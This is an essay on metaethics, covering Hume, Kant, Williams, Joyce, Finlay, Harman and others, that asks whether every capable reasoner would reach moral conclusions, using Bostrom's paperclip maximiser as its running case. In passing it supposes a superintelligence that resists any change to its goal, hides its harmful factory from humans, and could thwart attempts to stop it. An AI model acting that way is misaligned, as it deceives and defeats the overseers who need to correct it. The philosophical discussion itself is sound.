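# Would any sufficiently capable reasoner reach moral conclusions, whatever its starting goals?

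## The question and the terms needed to state it

The paperclip maximiser is an imagined agent whose only final goal is that there be as many paperclips as possible. A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, not as a means to something else. The example is a modern form of an old problem in moral philosophy, which is whether correct reasoning by itself leads an agent to moral conclusions or does so only if the agent already cares about the right things. *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2003), imagines well-meaning programmers who make a mistake in designing the goals of a superintelligence, an intellect that vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field. The machine starts turning the Earth, and then growing regions of space, into paperclip factories. It also resists any attempt to change its goal,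 because it would make fewer paperclips if it stopped wanting them.

LessWrong's wiki entry *Paperclip maximizer* says that paperclips suit the example because the goal stirs little emotion, unlike curing cancer or winning wars, and because nobody is likely to build such a machine. It adds that the maximiser harms humans as a side effect, by using up resources they need to survive. Arbital's *Paperclip maximizer* explains that "paperclip" is also shorthand for any goal some way from what humans prefer, including goals much harder for a human to understand.

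Suppose the maximiser makes no factual mistakes. It knows that its factories are poisoning a city, correctly predicts the deaths, and has chosen the most efficient method of production. Its indifference to the people it harms might still be an error in reasoning, like a mistake in arithmetic, or its reasoning might be sound and the problem might lie entirely in what it wants.

### Belief, reasons and motivation

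"Reaching moral conclusions" can mean three different things:

- **Moral belief.** The maximiser believes that poisoning the city is wrong.
- **Normative reason.** Some consideration counts in favour of the maximiser's sparing the city, whether or not it notices.
- **Motivation.** The maximiser wants, at least to some degree, to spare the city.

Convergence is agreement among correct reasoners who start from different goals. A claim that such reasoners converge on morality may be about any of the three.

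The maximiser could have the belief without the motivation. It has a practical reason to study ethics, because it needs to predict which of its projects humans will try to stop. Bostrom expects a superintelligence to answer ethical questions more accurately than humans do, to the extent that reasoning and evidence can answer them. The maximiser correctly concludes that poisoning the city is wrong, but it uses that belief only for planning, as it would a belief about the price of steel, and so hides the factory better.

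Moral philosophers call a human version of this character the amoralist. *Externalism or Bust* (Stuart 2022) discusses Julia Markovits's description of a person who recognises what morality requires and wonders why he should comply. Markovits compares moral requirements to the rules of an old-fashioned religion, which may refer to me too without giving me any real reason to follow them.

Motivational internalists would deny that the maximiser's belief is a moral belief, because they hold that anyone who sincerely judges an act morally required necessarily has some motivation to do it. On their view, the machine has learned only what humans call wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on moral motivation (2006) reports the weaker observation that our moral judgments typically motivate us to some degree. This is an observation about people and may not hold for a mind built differently.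 Philosophers still debate the gap between belief and action. *Comments on Williamson Good as Usual* (2026), a reply to the philosopher Timothy Williamson, grants that realism about normative properties is easy to establish and places the underlying problem in action, not in truth or reference.

The reasons for an agent to do something can also differ from the reasons that motivate the agent. A consideration that counts in favour of an agent's doing something is a normative reason, and one for which the agent in fact acts is a motivating reason. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016), a finance minister introduces a tax on sugary drinks. The fact that the tax will reduce child obesity is a normative reason for it. If the minister is corrupt and acts to help her husband's low-sugar drinks company, the company's profit is her motivating reason,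 but it does not count in favour of her introducing the tax as minister. In Derek Parfit's example, someone jumps into a canal without noticing that it is frozen. The ice was a reason not to jump, but it could not motivate a person who did not know about it.

A review of Richard Joyce's *The Myth of Morality* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews holds that an agent can ignore a reason without being irrational. An abusive husband may have reason to stop, the reviewer argues, but his failure to acknowledge it makes him cruel and insensitive rather than irrational. Someone could therefore hold that the maximiser has a reason to spare the city and still deny that its indifference is irrational.

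### Hume and Kant on what reason can do

The two classic positions on the maximiser's case both date from the eighteenth century. In *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature*, Hume argued that reason alone never moves anyone to act. He held that reason either compares ideas, as in mathematics, or traces causes and effects. A merchant adds up his accounts to learn what sum will pay his debt, but the arithmetic does not make him want to pay it. The impulse to act comes from the prospect of pleasure or pain, and reasoning only directs it towards whatever will produce the pleasure or avoid the pain. If we are indifferent to both a cause and its effect, learning that they are connected will not move us. Reason cannot hold back a passion either, because only a contrary impulse can oppose an impulse.

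Hume also argues that a passion cannot conflict with the truth because, unlike a belief, it does not represent the world. We can call a passion unreasonable only when it rests on a belief in something that does not exist, or when the agent chooses means that will not achieve the end. Even then, the fault lies in the judgment. On this view, it is not contrary to reason for a man to prefer the destruction of the whole world to a scratch on his finger, or to knowingly choose a smaller benefit for himself over a larger one. Hume's argument therefore gives self-interest no more rational backing than morality.

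The maximiser passes this test because its beliefs are true and its means are sufficient. Hume thinks this verdict feels wrong because some desires, such as benevolence and kindness to children, are so calm that people mistake them for reason. Someone who cools down, thinks again and decides to spare the city may credit reason for a decision that a calm desire caused. An agent without that desire could think for just as long without changing its decision.

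Kant held the opposite view, and in *Fundamental Principles of the Metaphysic of Morals* (1785) he stated it by distinguishing two kinds of command. A hypothetical imperative presents an action as a means to something else that one wants or might want. Instructions for curing a patient and instructions for poisoning one are of equal value in this respect, since each set serves its purpose perfectly. Anyone can escape a hypothetical imperative by giving up the purpose. Kant says that advice on how to be happy is also hypothetical, even though he thinks all human beings want happiness, because the advice still depends on that goal.

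A categorical imperative has no such condition, so an agent cannot escape it by giving up a purpose. Kant thinks its content follows from its form, and that it requires us to act only on a principle that we can at the same time will to become a universal law. He applies this to a man who borrows money on a promise he knows he cannot keep. If everyone in difficulty did the same, nobody would believe such promises, and the man's own scheme would be impossible. In another formulation, Kant says every rational being exists as an end in itself, and we must never treat such a being merely as a means. If this principle holds, a maximiser that regards a city's inhabitants as an obstacle or a supply of material violates it.

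Kant intended this as a rule for all rational beings. In the preface to the same book, which newer translations title *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals*, he writes that the command not to lie is valid for other rational beings as well as humans. He therefore grounds the command in reason itself rather than in human nature or feeling, so reason must be able to set an end and not merely find the means to one. The corresponding normative reasons are called categorical reasons, and they do not depend on the agent's desires or interests.

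Kant says that he has not yet proved that any categorical imperative exists, and that no example could prove it, because an apparently dutiful act may always be motivated by a hidden fear or interest. He also does not think that intelligence makes anyone good. He writes that intelligence without a good will can do extreme harm, and that a villain's coolness makes him more dangerous. A maximiser that qualified as a rational being would be bound by Kant's moral law whether or not it ever obeyed.

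### Williams on internal reasons

Modern philosophers usually frame this dispute in terms of reasons, not the faculty of reason. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Williams, Bernard Arthur Owen (1929–2003)* (1998), Kant held that knowing something is right gives a person a reason to do it, independently of desire. Williams resisted this view in *Internal and external reasons*. On the internal reading, "A has a reason to do X" is true only if A has some motive that doing X would serve. On the external reading, the statement can be true whatever A's motives are. Williams's later formula, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, has become the usual definition. On this definition, a person has a reason to act only if he could reach the conclusion to act "by a sound deliberative route from the motivations he already has".

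The word "sound" is needed because, for Williams, a desire gives no reason when it depends on a false belief, or when the agent is wrong about what will satisfy it. Williams imagines a man who wants a gin and tonic and believes that the bottle in front of him contains gin, when it actually contains petrol. If he mixes the petrol with tonic and drinks it, his desire and his belief explain what he did, and he acted rationally relative to that belief. Williams still denies that he had a reason to drink it. A person may also have an internal reason without knowing it, because he is unaware of a fact that would move him, given what he already wants.

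Williams counts many kinds of thinking as deliberation, so an agent's internal reasons are not simply whatever it feels like doing. Deliberation includes finding the means to an end, fitting several projects into a sequence, deciding which of two conflicting aims matters more, and working out what would make for an entertaining evening. It also includes imagination, since someone who pictures an outcome vividly may lose the desire for it or acquire a new one. The motivations from which a person deliberates can include loyalties, emotional habits and commitments, and they need not be selfish. Williams accepts that no fixed boundary separates rational thought from inspiration and conversion. How far deliberation could change the maximiser's goal of making paperclips will depend partly on how much one counts as rational thought.

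Williams illustrates external reasons with Henry James's story of Owen Wingrave, whose family insists that he join the army because his male ancestors were all soldiers. Owen hates everything about military life, and nothing he cares about would lead him there. His family would still say he has a reason to join, even if they knew this. Williams argues that a defender of external reasons has to claim roughly that Owen would come to want to join if he deliberated rationally, *whatever motivations he originally had*. Williams sees no way for that to be true, since Owen has no motive from which such deliberation could start. If we replace "join the army" with "spare the city", the defender's claim becomes a claim about convergence in motivation.

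Many people want to accept both sides of this dispute. They think a reason must be able to motivate the person who has it, and also that everyone has reason not to torture the innocent, whatever they want. Stuart sorts the responses into three groups. Error theory accepts that reasons must be able to motivate and denies that moral reasons exist. Externalism keeps moral reasons and drops that requirement. The remaining responses try to reconcile the two beliefs.

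### The exact question

Practical reasoning is reasoning whose conclusion is a decision, an intention or a change in what one wants. A specification of correct practical reasoning would state which steps towards such a conclusion are good ones. The question is whether there is a specification that meets four conditions:

- (a) it is not moral by definition;
- (b) it fits a scientific picture of the world;
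- (c) it applies to every agent;
- (d) it yields broadly moral output.

It is easy to meet any one of these conditions by failing another. A philosopher could include "give weight to the suffering of others" in the definition of good reasoning, so that the maximiser counts as reasoning badly, but that only relabels its indifference as a mistake, which (a) forbids. Condition (b) excludes an appeal to commands or faculties that have no place in nature. In *Metaethical pluralism*, Joyce uses the name "global naturalism" for the principle that whatever we admit into our account of what exists must fit, in some way, with the scientific worldview. An account that starts from human sympathy might satisfy everything except (c), because the maximiser has no sympathy. Means-end reasoning is available to every agent and involves nothing mysterious, but it has difficulty with (d), because Kant's poisoner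 can use it just as well as his physician can. "Broadly moral" can remain a loose phrase. Correct reasoners need not agree about every disputed question in ethics, but they would have to agree on something like not killing a city's inhabitants to make paperclips.

Practical reasoning ends in a decision or a change of desire, so a moral belief that the maximiser merely stores alongside its data on steel prices would not satisfy (d). Capable reasoning also need not be correct reasoning. Even if somebody found a specification that met all four conditions, an agent might excel at engineering and strategy and still fail to reason in the way specified.

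The answer matters to metaethics, the branch of philosophy that asks what moral claims are about and whether any of them is true. If, as Joyce argues, moral claims imply that every agent has inescapable reasons, and no acceptable account of practical reasoning supplies such reasons, then all moral claims are untrue. The answer also matters to forecasts about very capable machines. If capable reasoners converge in motivation, a mistake in a machine's original goal might correct itself as the machine improved. But if Bostrom's later orthogonality thesis is right, and more or less any level of intelligence can be combined with more or less any final goal, the machine may keep whatever goal its designers gave it. Bostrom thinks the first superintelligence could quite possibly thwart any attempt to stop it. Convergence in belief alone would help less. People could ask such a machine their hardest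 ethical questions and hope for better answers than their own, but only if it had some motive to answer honestly.

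## Joyce: morality claims reasons that no agent can escape

In *The Myth of Morality*, Joyce (2001) defends an error theory of morality. He thinks that people who call an act wrong are trying to state a fact, and that they always fail because the facts they need do not exist. He argues that moral talk has the same fault as talk of phlogiston, a substance that chemists before Lavoisier's work on oxygen thought burnable things contain and give off as they burn. Those chemists agreed on where to find phlogiston and could point to any flame as an example, but they were mistaken every time they called something phlogiston, because there is no such substance.

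Many false beliefs about a thing don't imply that the thing doesn't exist. People once thought water was an element, and we say that they were wrong about water, not that there was no water. Joyce uses a translation test to tell the two cases apart. Suppose a foreign people use a word much as the old chemists used "phlogiston", but deny that burning things release the stuff. If we would refuse to translate their word as "phlogiston", then the belief that burning things release phlogiston is what Joyce calls a non-negotiable part of the concept. Once that belief turns out to be false, we have to conclude that nothing is phlogiston.

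His other example is *tapu*, the Polynesian idea from which English gets "taboo". Tapu is a kind of pollution that can be in an object, pass to people who touch it and be removed by ritual washing. A visitor who does not believe in such pollution has to conclude that nothing is tapu, however easily the islanders use the word. The visitor cannot translate it as "morally forbidden" and merely disagree with the islanders about which acts are forbidden.

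To establish an error theory of morality, Joyce therefore has to find a non-negotiable belief in moral talk and show that it is false. He takes this plan from J. L. Mackie, who argued in *Ethics* (1977) that moral claims presuppose requirements that nobody has imposed and that are part of the nature of things. Looking for something more exact, Joyce first considers motivational internalism, which ties sincere moral judgement to motivation. He thinks it is false, because some people apparently do wrong precisely because they judge it to be wrong. Shakespeare's Aaron, for example, dies in *Titus Andronicus* repenting any good deed he may have done. But Joyce also doubts that moral talk depends on internalism, and if it doesn't, refuting internalism would not establish an error theory. He settles instead on a belief about reasons.

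### The argument from categorical reasons

The argument has five steps:

1. If you morally ought to do something, you ought to do it whether or not you care to, and whether or not it would serve your desires or interests.
2. If you morally ought to do something, you have a reason to do it.
3. So if you morally ought to do something, you can have a reason to do it whatever your desires and interests are.
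4. Nobody can make sense of such a reason.
5. So nobody is ever under a moral obligation.

Suppose the paperclip maximiser morally ought to spare the city, even though doing so would serve none of its desires. Anyone who morally ought to do something has a reason to do it, so the maximiser would have a reason to spare the city that doesn't depend on its desires. Such a reason would be categorical, and Joyce denies that categorical reasons exist.

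The opening premise treats moral demands as categorical imperatives in Kant's sense, which fits how people ordinarily judge. "You ought not to kill her" still applies to a killer who explains that he would gain nothing by letting her live. We condemn a murder without first asking what the murderer wanted, and Joyce holds that a system of values with no room for such condemnation would not be a moral system.

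The link between obligations and reasons is trivial in one weak sense of "reason". Joyce illustrates this with Celadus, a Thracian whom the Romans have forced to fight as a gladiator. The rules of combat forbid throwing sand in an opponent's eyes, but Celadus is losing, and throwing sand would save his life. The rule applies to him although he never agreed to it and obeying it would serve nothing he wants, so a spectator could correctly say that he ought not to throw the sand. Yet he has no real reason to obey, only what Joyce calls an institutional reason, a consideration that counts according to the gladiators' code. Similarly, the etiquette rule against talking with your mouth full applies to a boor who cares nothing for manners, though he may have no real reason to follow it. R. Jay Wallace, who reviewed the book for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, would drop the phrase "institutional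 reason". He thinks that rules sometimes give an agent a genuine reason and otherwise give no reason at all.

If the argument used "reason" in this weak sense, it would fail, since institutional reasons plainly exist and any moral code could supply them. Joyce must mean that moral obligations bring real reasons, and he thinks ordinary speakers mean this too. Most of us would admit, if pressed, that Celadus may as well ignore the code, but few would say that the moral rules a murderer broke had no bearing on what he had reason to do. Joyce adds that if I tell James I want him to do something, he can reply that he has no interest in satisfying my wants. If I tell him that morality requires it, I seem to have given him a reason he cannot set aside in that way, which helps explain why people use moral language to influence each other.

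### One standard, different reasons

Joyce argues that an agent cannot coherently reject practical rationality in the way that Celadus can reject an institution like the gladiators' code. When Celadus asks what the code is to him, he is asking for a reason to follow it, and the code cannot provide one. Someone who asks what practical rationality is to her is also asking for a reason. But practical rationality is whatever determines our reasons for acting, so her question already appeals to the standards she is trying to reject. This argument leaves open what our reasons are, and an agent that cannot coherently reject practical rationality may still have very few moral reasons.

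*The Error in the Error Theory* (Finlay 2008) explains that Joyce partly shares his account of these reasons with the philosopher Michael Smith. On this account, an agent has a reason to do something if and only if a cognitively improved version of the agent, with true beliefs in place of false ones and no mistakes in deliberation, would want the actual agent to do it. Smith hopes that all such improved agents would want the same things. Joyce argues that they would not, because what an improved agent wants still depends on the actual agent's attitudes and dispositions. An improved Celadus, who still wants to live, would want the actual Celadus to throw the sand, while an improved paperclip maximiser would want better factories.

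On this account the same standard applies to everyone, but what it requires depends on the agent, just as the instruction to write down your own height applies to everyone in a room and yields different numbers. Joyce concludes that "there is a reason to spare the city" is incomplete until the speaker says whose reason it is. "Poisoning the city is wrong", as ordinary speakers use it, is complete without naming an agent. Because the requirements of rationality vary with the agent and those of morality do not, moral requirements cannot be requirements of rationality. Gilbert Harman accepts that reasons vary and proposes a morality that varies with them, but Joyce replies that this would no longer be morality.

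Joyce raises two different objections to categorical reasons, and they support conclusions of different strength. The numbered argument depends on the claim that nobody can make sense of such reasons. If the idea is incoherent, nothing can be morally obligatory. Elsewhere in the book, in a sentence that Finlay quotes, Joyce says that there are "no defensible grounds for thinking that such reasons exist". If we merely lack grounds for believing in them, we should doubt that anything is morally obligatory, and whether we should go further and deny it depends on how hard people have looked.

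### Practical clout and the burden on the naturalist

Joyce's later book, *The Evolution of Morality* (2006), uses a different argument to reach a more cautious conclusion, that our moral beliefs are unjustified, though not necessarily false. In its central thought experiment, described in Newnham's (2019) thesis on evolutionary arguments about ethics, you discover that your belief that Napoleon lost at Waterloo came from a pill, not from evidence. The belief may still be true, but you should suspend it until you find independent support. Joyce argues that natural selection gave humans a moral sense because moral judgement encouraged cooperation, and that this explanation works whether or not any moral judgement is true. The explanation for simple arithmetic does depend on its truth, because an ancestor who was chased by three lions and saw two give up needed to know that one was left. Wallace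 answers that selection would have worked through our general capacity for belief, which normally responds to evidence. *Evolution, naturalism, and the worthwhile* (2011) argues that developed moralities can put the moral sense to new uses, and *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments Meet Evolutionary Science* questions the evolutionary hypotheses themselves.

Moral naturalism holds that moral facts are natural facts, for example facts about which acts cause suffering. If that is right, moral facts may have helped to shape our ancestors' judgements, which leaves a gap in the debunking argument. Joyce therefore argues against naturalism in the sixth chapter, and his argument depends on a property he calls practical clout.

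Joyce thinks a moral demand must have practical clout, which combines inescapability and authority. A demand is inescapable if it applies to an agent whatever the agent wants, and it has authority if it gives the agent a real reason to comply. Etiquette is inescapable but lacks authority, because its rules apply even to a boor who doesn't care about them, yet give him no real reason to follow them. Advice to catch a train has authority for someone who wants to get to town, but it doesn't apply to someone who would rather stay at home. On his view, a moral demand must give every agent a real reason to comply, whatever the agent wants.

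A naturalist who accepts this has to show that some natural facts actually have clout, not just that they could. In a comparison that Newnham quotes, Joyce grants that talk of ghosts would be respectable if ghostly properties fitted comfortably into a scientific picture of the world, but this gives nobody any reason to believe in ghosts.

The naturalist might try to derive clout from practical reasoning. On this proposal, an agent has a reason to do whatever correct reasoning would lead it to do, and correct reasoning leads every agent to broadly moral conclusions. Moral demands would then have authority, because every agent would have reason to follow them, and they would be inescapable, because an agent's starting desires would make no difference. Joyce demands that the naturalist say what correct reasoning is. The account must be substantive enough for us to work out where reasoning leads,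 and it must not depend on anything a naturalist cannot accept.

Defining correct reasoning as reasoning that heeds moral reasons doesn't show that the maximiser has such reasons. The definition guarantees that correct reasoning reaches moral conclusions, but to apply it we would already need to know which moral reasons there are and that the maximiser has them, which is what the account was supposed to establish. Similarly, the definition of correct addition as addition that gives the right sum is true, but it doesn't help anyone add seven and five, because it gives no procedure for adding.

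The same device would serve any goal. An admirer of paperclips could define correct reasoning as reasoning that heeds the importance of paperclips, and every human who neglects them would then reason badly. The moral definition is no better in form than this one. If the naturalist insists that the moral definition captures what "correct" means, the maximiser can ask, as Celadus did, why it should care about being correct in that sense. Joyce's defence of practical rationality does not help here, since it covers whatever determines an agent's real reasons, and the naturalist has not yet shown that the preferred kind of reasoning does so.

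If a definition mentions other people's interests instead of moral reasons, its defender still has to show that an agent who ignores strangers is reasoning badly. Means-end reasoning serves any goal equally well, as in Kant's example of the physician who uses it to heal and the poisoner who uses it to kill. Joyce does not prove that every possible account must fail in one of these ways. Newnham reports that Joyce considers a full refutation of naturalism beyond the scope of the book and aims only to show how much the naturalist has left to explain.

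### Morality without clout

The naturalist can also give up clout and say that "wrong" refers to some natural property, such as causing needless distress, whether or not everyone has a reason to avoid acts that have it. Joyce considers a woman who wonders why she should not steal a newspaper. We can tell her that the theft would distress its owner. He argues that we give her no further reason if we add that wrongness is the property of causing needless distress.

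Joyce calls such a morality "too wimpy to be mistaken for morality". As Newnham quotes him, he objects that it would weaken our ability to criticise wrongdoers, might encourage some people to do wrong, and would make moral language redundant.

The complaint about criticism has some force. A criminal who learns that he had no reason to act otherwise can agree that his act was wrong and regard the matter as closed. We could still say that he was cruel, explain how he harmed his victims and lock him up, but we could no longer accuse him of ignoring reasons of his own.

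The risk that a theory will encourage wrongdoing is weak evidence about what moral words mean. Joyce's own theory carries a similar risk, since a thief who accepts it also learns that he has no categorical reason to stop. Newnham adds that some people will not care about morality however philosophers conceive of it.

Jon Tresan replies to Joyce on redundancy in *Question authority* (2010), a defence of moral naturalism without clout. According to Newnham, his main objection is that Joyce assumes moral words must do more than help us think and talk about part of the natural world. Naturalists have no reason to accept that standard, and we do not apply it elsewhere. "Poisonous", for example, refers to a chemical effect on the body. Someone who already knows that a mushroom will destroy her liver gets no extra reason to avoid it from hearing that it is poisonous, but the word is still useful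 because it groups very different substances by something that matters to us. "Wrong" might group acts in the same way. Tresan thinks that moral realists, who hold that some moral claims are true independently of what anyone thinks of them, can accept most of Joyce's account of moral practice. They need to reject only one of Joyce's claims besides his conclusion that obligations are myths.

Joyce could answer that people don't need to be persuaded to care about poison, whereas morality has to influence people who would rather not comply. He holds that moral thinking helps people resist temptation because they take its demands to be more than statements about what they want and need. That is a plausible psychological claim, but a belief can help people control themselves without being part of what moral words mean.

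### Foot and Finlay on what moral words mean

Philippa Foot made the best-known challenge to the idea that morality needs categorical reasons in *Morality as a System of Hypothetical Imperatives* (1972). She observed that rules of etiquette apply even to people who do not care about them, without giving those people a reason to comply. A moral "ought" may apply to an indifferent person in the same way. On her view, a person who rejects morality may be a villain without being irrational, while people who care about justice or about others' suffering have reasons to act morally because they care. Foot later retracted this view. Joyce agrees with her about etiquette, but he thinks that when we make moral judgments, we claim that people have reasons to comply whatever they care about.

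Stephen Finlay argues that we need not be claiming more. He agrees with Joyce that no demand has authority over an agent regardless of what the agent cares about, and he once accepted the error theory himself. He now thinks moral claims are relational, meaning that an act is wrong relative to some standard or end, such as preventing suffering. Speakers leave the standard unstated because their listeners usually share it, just as a rugby captain doesn't begin every instruction with "if you want to win". On this view, we condemn Charles Manson without asking what he wanted because we are measuring his acts against ends that matter to us. Finlay says we can do this without supposing that those ends had any authority for him.

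Joyce's main evidence against such a reading is that we blame wrongdoers whatever they want. He thinks that to blame someone is to judge that they failed to respond to reasons that had authority for them, so we must take moral reasons to have authority for everyone. Finlay points out that we do not usually blame people who ignore good prudential reasons, for instance by neglecting their own interests. He suggests that we blame people when bad character leads them to act against things that matter to us, and that we excuse people who act in ignorance because their acts do not reveal bad character. He admits that this does not refute Joyce, but it does mean that the practice of blame fits both theories and so does not favor the error theory.

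Finlay also argues that moral claims could be true even if every speaker believed in categorical reasons. He compares them to claims about motion, which many people assumed was absolute until they understood that it is relative to a frame of reference. Suppose an ancient sailor sees an anchored ship and a drifting one, and says that only the second has moved. His theory of motion may be false, but his claim about the ships is true because he is responding to a real change in their positions. Finlay thinks that someone who condemns child abuse is likewise responding to a real relation between the act and the child's wellbeing. Joyce agrees that the sailor's claim is true but rejects the comparison with morality. He says that people had hardly thought about relative motion, whereas they have always known of the idea that values are relative and have overwhelmingly refused to apply it to morality.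 Finlay doubts that the refusal is so general, and notes that many students move towards relativism as soon as they think about the subject.

Joyce replied in *The Error in "The Error in the Error Theory"*, which Finlay (2010) quotes and answers in *Errors upon Errors*. Joyce asks us to imagine a judge at the Nuremberg trials who begins his condemnation of the Nazis with the words "According to our standards". We would feel the judge had said too little and would want the phrase removed. Joyce thinks a relational theory directs our attention to ourselves and our contingent feelings when it ought to be on what the defendants did.

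Finlay agrees that the judge has said too little, but he denies that his theory is about the judge's feelings. On his view, a moral claim refers to an end, such as general human wellbeing, but not to that end *as ours*. The judge can therefore truthfully say that the defendants' acts were wrong whatever moral standards anyone holds, because mass murder would be bad for human wellbeing even if people's standards changed. A speaker who leaves the end unstated talks as if everyone present already shares it, which is a way of demanding that they do. A judge who adds "according to our standards" gives up that demand and so weakens the condemnation.

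The reply also includes a complaint that Finlay has attacked the wrong premise. Joyce says that his argument depends on the objectivity of moral demands, and that he could do without the claim that they are non-relative. Finlay answers by separating three kinds of "ought":

| Form of the claim | What it is relative to | Does it give the agent a real reason? |
|---|---|---|
| "You ought to, given what you want" | The agent's desires | Yes |
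| "You ought to, under this code" | A set of rules or an end | Only if the agent cares about the rules or the end |
| "You ought to", without qualification | Nothing | Yes, if there were any such claims that were true |

Joyce and Finlay both think that no claims of the unqualified kind are true. Joyce holds that moral claims are of this kind and are therefore all untrue, while Finlay holds that they are relative to an end and often true. Finlay concludes that the error theory fails if a relational reading is correct, so Joyce's position depends on morality being non-relative.

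Finlay has the stronger argument about the judge, because Joyce's objection applies only to theories that make morality relative to the speaker. He has more difficulty explaining moral disagreement. On his theory, if one person condemns an act in relation to human wellbeing and another approves of it in relation to racial purity, both claims could be true. Finlay says that the two people are opposing each other's ends while talking as if they were disputing a fact, and that such arguments are rarer than philosophers suppose. People who argue about abortion, for example, usually share the premise that it is wrong to kill innocent persons. He allows that some moral claims may rest on a false belief in categorical reasons, but denies that all do.

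Joyce's translation test does not settle whether moral words imply reasons that no agent can escape. A people might have a single word for cruelty, theft and betrayal, and feel guilt when they do such things and anger when others do, but think that a sufficiently alien creature would have no reason to avoid them. Joyce would presumably not translate their word as "morally wrong", but Finlay would. Most English speakers have probably never considered whether such a creature would have a reason, so it is hard to believe that the meaning of their moral words already contains an answer.

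The two also differ over where moral authority is supposed to come from. Finlay reports that Joyce no longer equates it with the authority of practical rationality, and speaks instead of an "inchoate practical oomph" that people attribute to moral demands. Finlay finds this puzzling. Joyce's argument is a serious challenge to philosophers' long-standing attempts to show that reason requires morality, but few philosophers have ever claimed that morality has an authority separate from reason, motivation and rhetoric, and it is unclear what would be missing without one. Farmer (2014), in *Dangerous Knowledge?*, proposes that moral authority is social and that people can recognise it as their own creation and still live by it. He thinks Joyce overlooks this possibility.

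None of this gives the maximiser a reason to spare the city. On Finlay's theory, it can correctly believe that poisoning the inhabitants is wrong, because that is a belief about what promotes human wellbeing, which anyone who understood human beings could work out. Reasoners could then easily converge on moral beliefs, but this would not change what the maximiser does. Finlay and Joyce disagree about whether moral claims are true, but they agree that an agent that doesn't care about the relevant ends has no reason to act on those claims.

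### Whether reasons depend on desires

Wallace accepts that morality purports to give categorical reasons, but he thinks Joyce has not shown that there are none. Wallace finds Joyce's main argument against such reasons in a few pages of the fifth chapter. Joyce begins with Williams's requirement that a reason be capable of moving the agent who has it. He adds the Humean view that every action results from a desire together with a belief about how to satisfy it. He concludes that a consideration can be a reason for an agent only if it is suitably connected to what the agent already desires.

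The conclusion does not follow. Suppose I see a stranger about to step in front of a tram, and I shout. Hume's theory may be right that I wanted to warn her when I shouted. But I may have wanted to warn her because I saw that she was in danger and took this as a reason. In that case my desire was a response to the reason, and the reason did not depend on my already having the desire. Wallace credits Thomas Nagel's *The Possibility of Altruism* with making this clear, and remarks that even Smith, the leading defender of the Humean theory of motivation, would not accept Joyce's inference. Philosophers have also tried to explain how recognising a reason could produce a new desire. Some suggest that being rational partly consists in having a higher-order disposition to form such desires, and others appeal to a capacity for choice that simpler agents lack.

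Wallace complains that an argument for so radical a conclusion should have examined these explanations, though he does not say that any of them is correct. He also notes that Joyce ends his earlier chapters on Smith by placing the burden of proof on anyone who believes in reasons that all rational agents would recognise. A defender of categorical reasons could reply that ordinary moral experience already supports them, so the burden falls on Joyce. But the tram example shows only that desire need not come first in a person who has the relevant disposition, which the maximiser may lack. To meet Joyce's demand, a philosopher would have to show that every correct reasoner has the disposition and that it responds to the stranger's danger, whatever else the reasoner wants.

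Joyce's own position has a similar difficulty. He says that reasons depend on an agent's desires *and interests*, and Wallace asks what role interests play. Some people do not care whether their future desires are satisfied, and no information or reflection would make them care. If such a man still has a reason to save for his old age, then not every reason depends on desire, and Joyce needs to explain why a person's own future can give him reasons even if he does not care about it, while other people's suffering cannot. If the man has no reason to save, then interests add no reasons beyond those that desires already provide, and only people who already care about their future have reason to be prudent.

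## Harman and Gauthier: moral reasons built from goals agents already have

Joyce thinks morality fails because an agent's reasons depend on what that agent wants. The philosophers Gilbert Harman and David Gauthier agree that reasons depend on wants, but they try to build morality from those wants. Harman came to this project through a puzzle about evidence.

### The burning cat and the vapour trail

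In *Ethics and observation*, the opening chapter of *The Nature of Morality* (1977), Harman asks whether we can test moral principles against the world as physicists test their theories. A physicist sees a vapour trail in a cloud chamber and thinks, "There goes a proton." You see some children pour petrol on a cat and set it alight, and you think that this is wrong. Both thoughts come without conscious reasoning, but both depend on what the observer has learned. Recognising a proton from its trail requires some physics, and recognising a burning cat requires knowing what cats and fire are. Depending on a theory therefore doesn't put moral perception at a disadvantage to scientific observation.

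Harman thinks the two thoughts differ in what explains them. To explain the physicist's thought, we normally suppose that a proton crossed the chamber and caused the trail. If training alone would have produced the same thought without a proton, the thought would not be evidence of protons. To explain your thought about the cat, we need to suppose that the children set it on fire with petrol and that you had a certain moral upbringing. Harman cannot see what the actual wrongness of the act would add to this explanation. Even if the children burned the cat *because* it was wrong, their belief that it was wrong would explain what they did.

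Observation supports mathematics better than it supports ethics. Numbers, like moral principles, do not act on our eyes, but physicists need numbers to explain what they observe, so observation supports arithmetic indirectly. Nobody seems to need a moral principle to explain an observation.

A lecture handout, *The Explanatory Argument for Nihilism* (2022), turns the challenge into an argument for nihilism, the view that there are no moral facts:

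1. A non-moral fact is evidence for a moral fact only if it entails the moral fact or the moral fact is part of its best explanation.
2. Moral facts never figure in the best explanation of anything non-moral.
3. No non-moral fact ever entails a moral fact.
4. So we cannot have evidence for any moral fact.
5. So there are no moral facts.

The final step is doubtful, since a detective with no evidence about who stole a painting should not conclude that nobody did. Harman rejects an earlier step. Koons (2000), in *Do Normative Facts Need to Explain?*, reads him as a nihilist, but Harman's second chapter explicitly denies that the most extreme nihilism follows automatically. He points out that facts about the average American citizen never explain what we observe about any particular American, yet we have plenty of evidence for them, because they consist of facts about individual Americans. If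 moral facts similarly consist of natural facts, the natural facts will entail them. If those natural facts also explain what we observe, moral facts will explain things too. Harman therefore responds to the challenge by looking for a reduction, an account of moral facts as complicated natural facts, and nihilism is what remains if nobody can find one.

Harman admits that the search is hard. We can define the average citizen exactly. Colours have no exact definition in terms of surfaces, light and nerves, but we still use them in explanations, as when we say that something looks green because it is yellow and the light is blue. Harman thinks that moral facts so far have neither an exact definition nor this kind of use in explanations.

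According to *The Evolutionary Argument for Nihilism* (2022), a handout from the same lecture course, Joyce relies on a version of this challenge in *The Evolution of Morality* when he moves from calling our moral beliefs unjustified to calling them probably false. A successful reduction would therefore weaken his argument as well as answer Harman's question.

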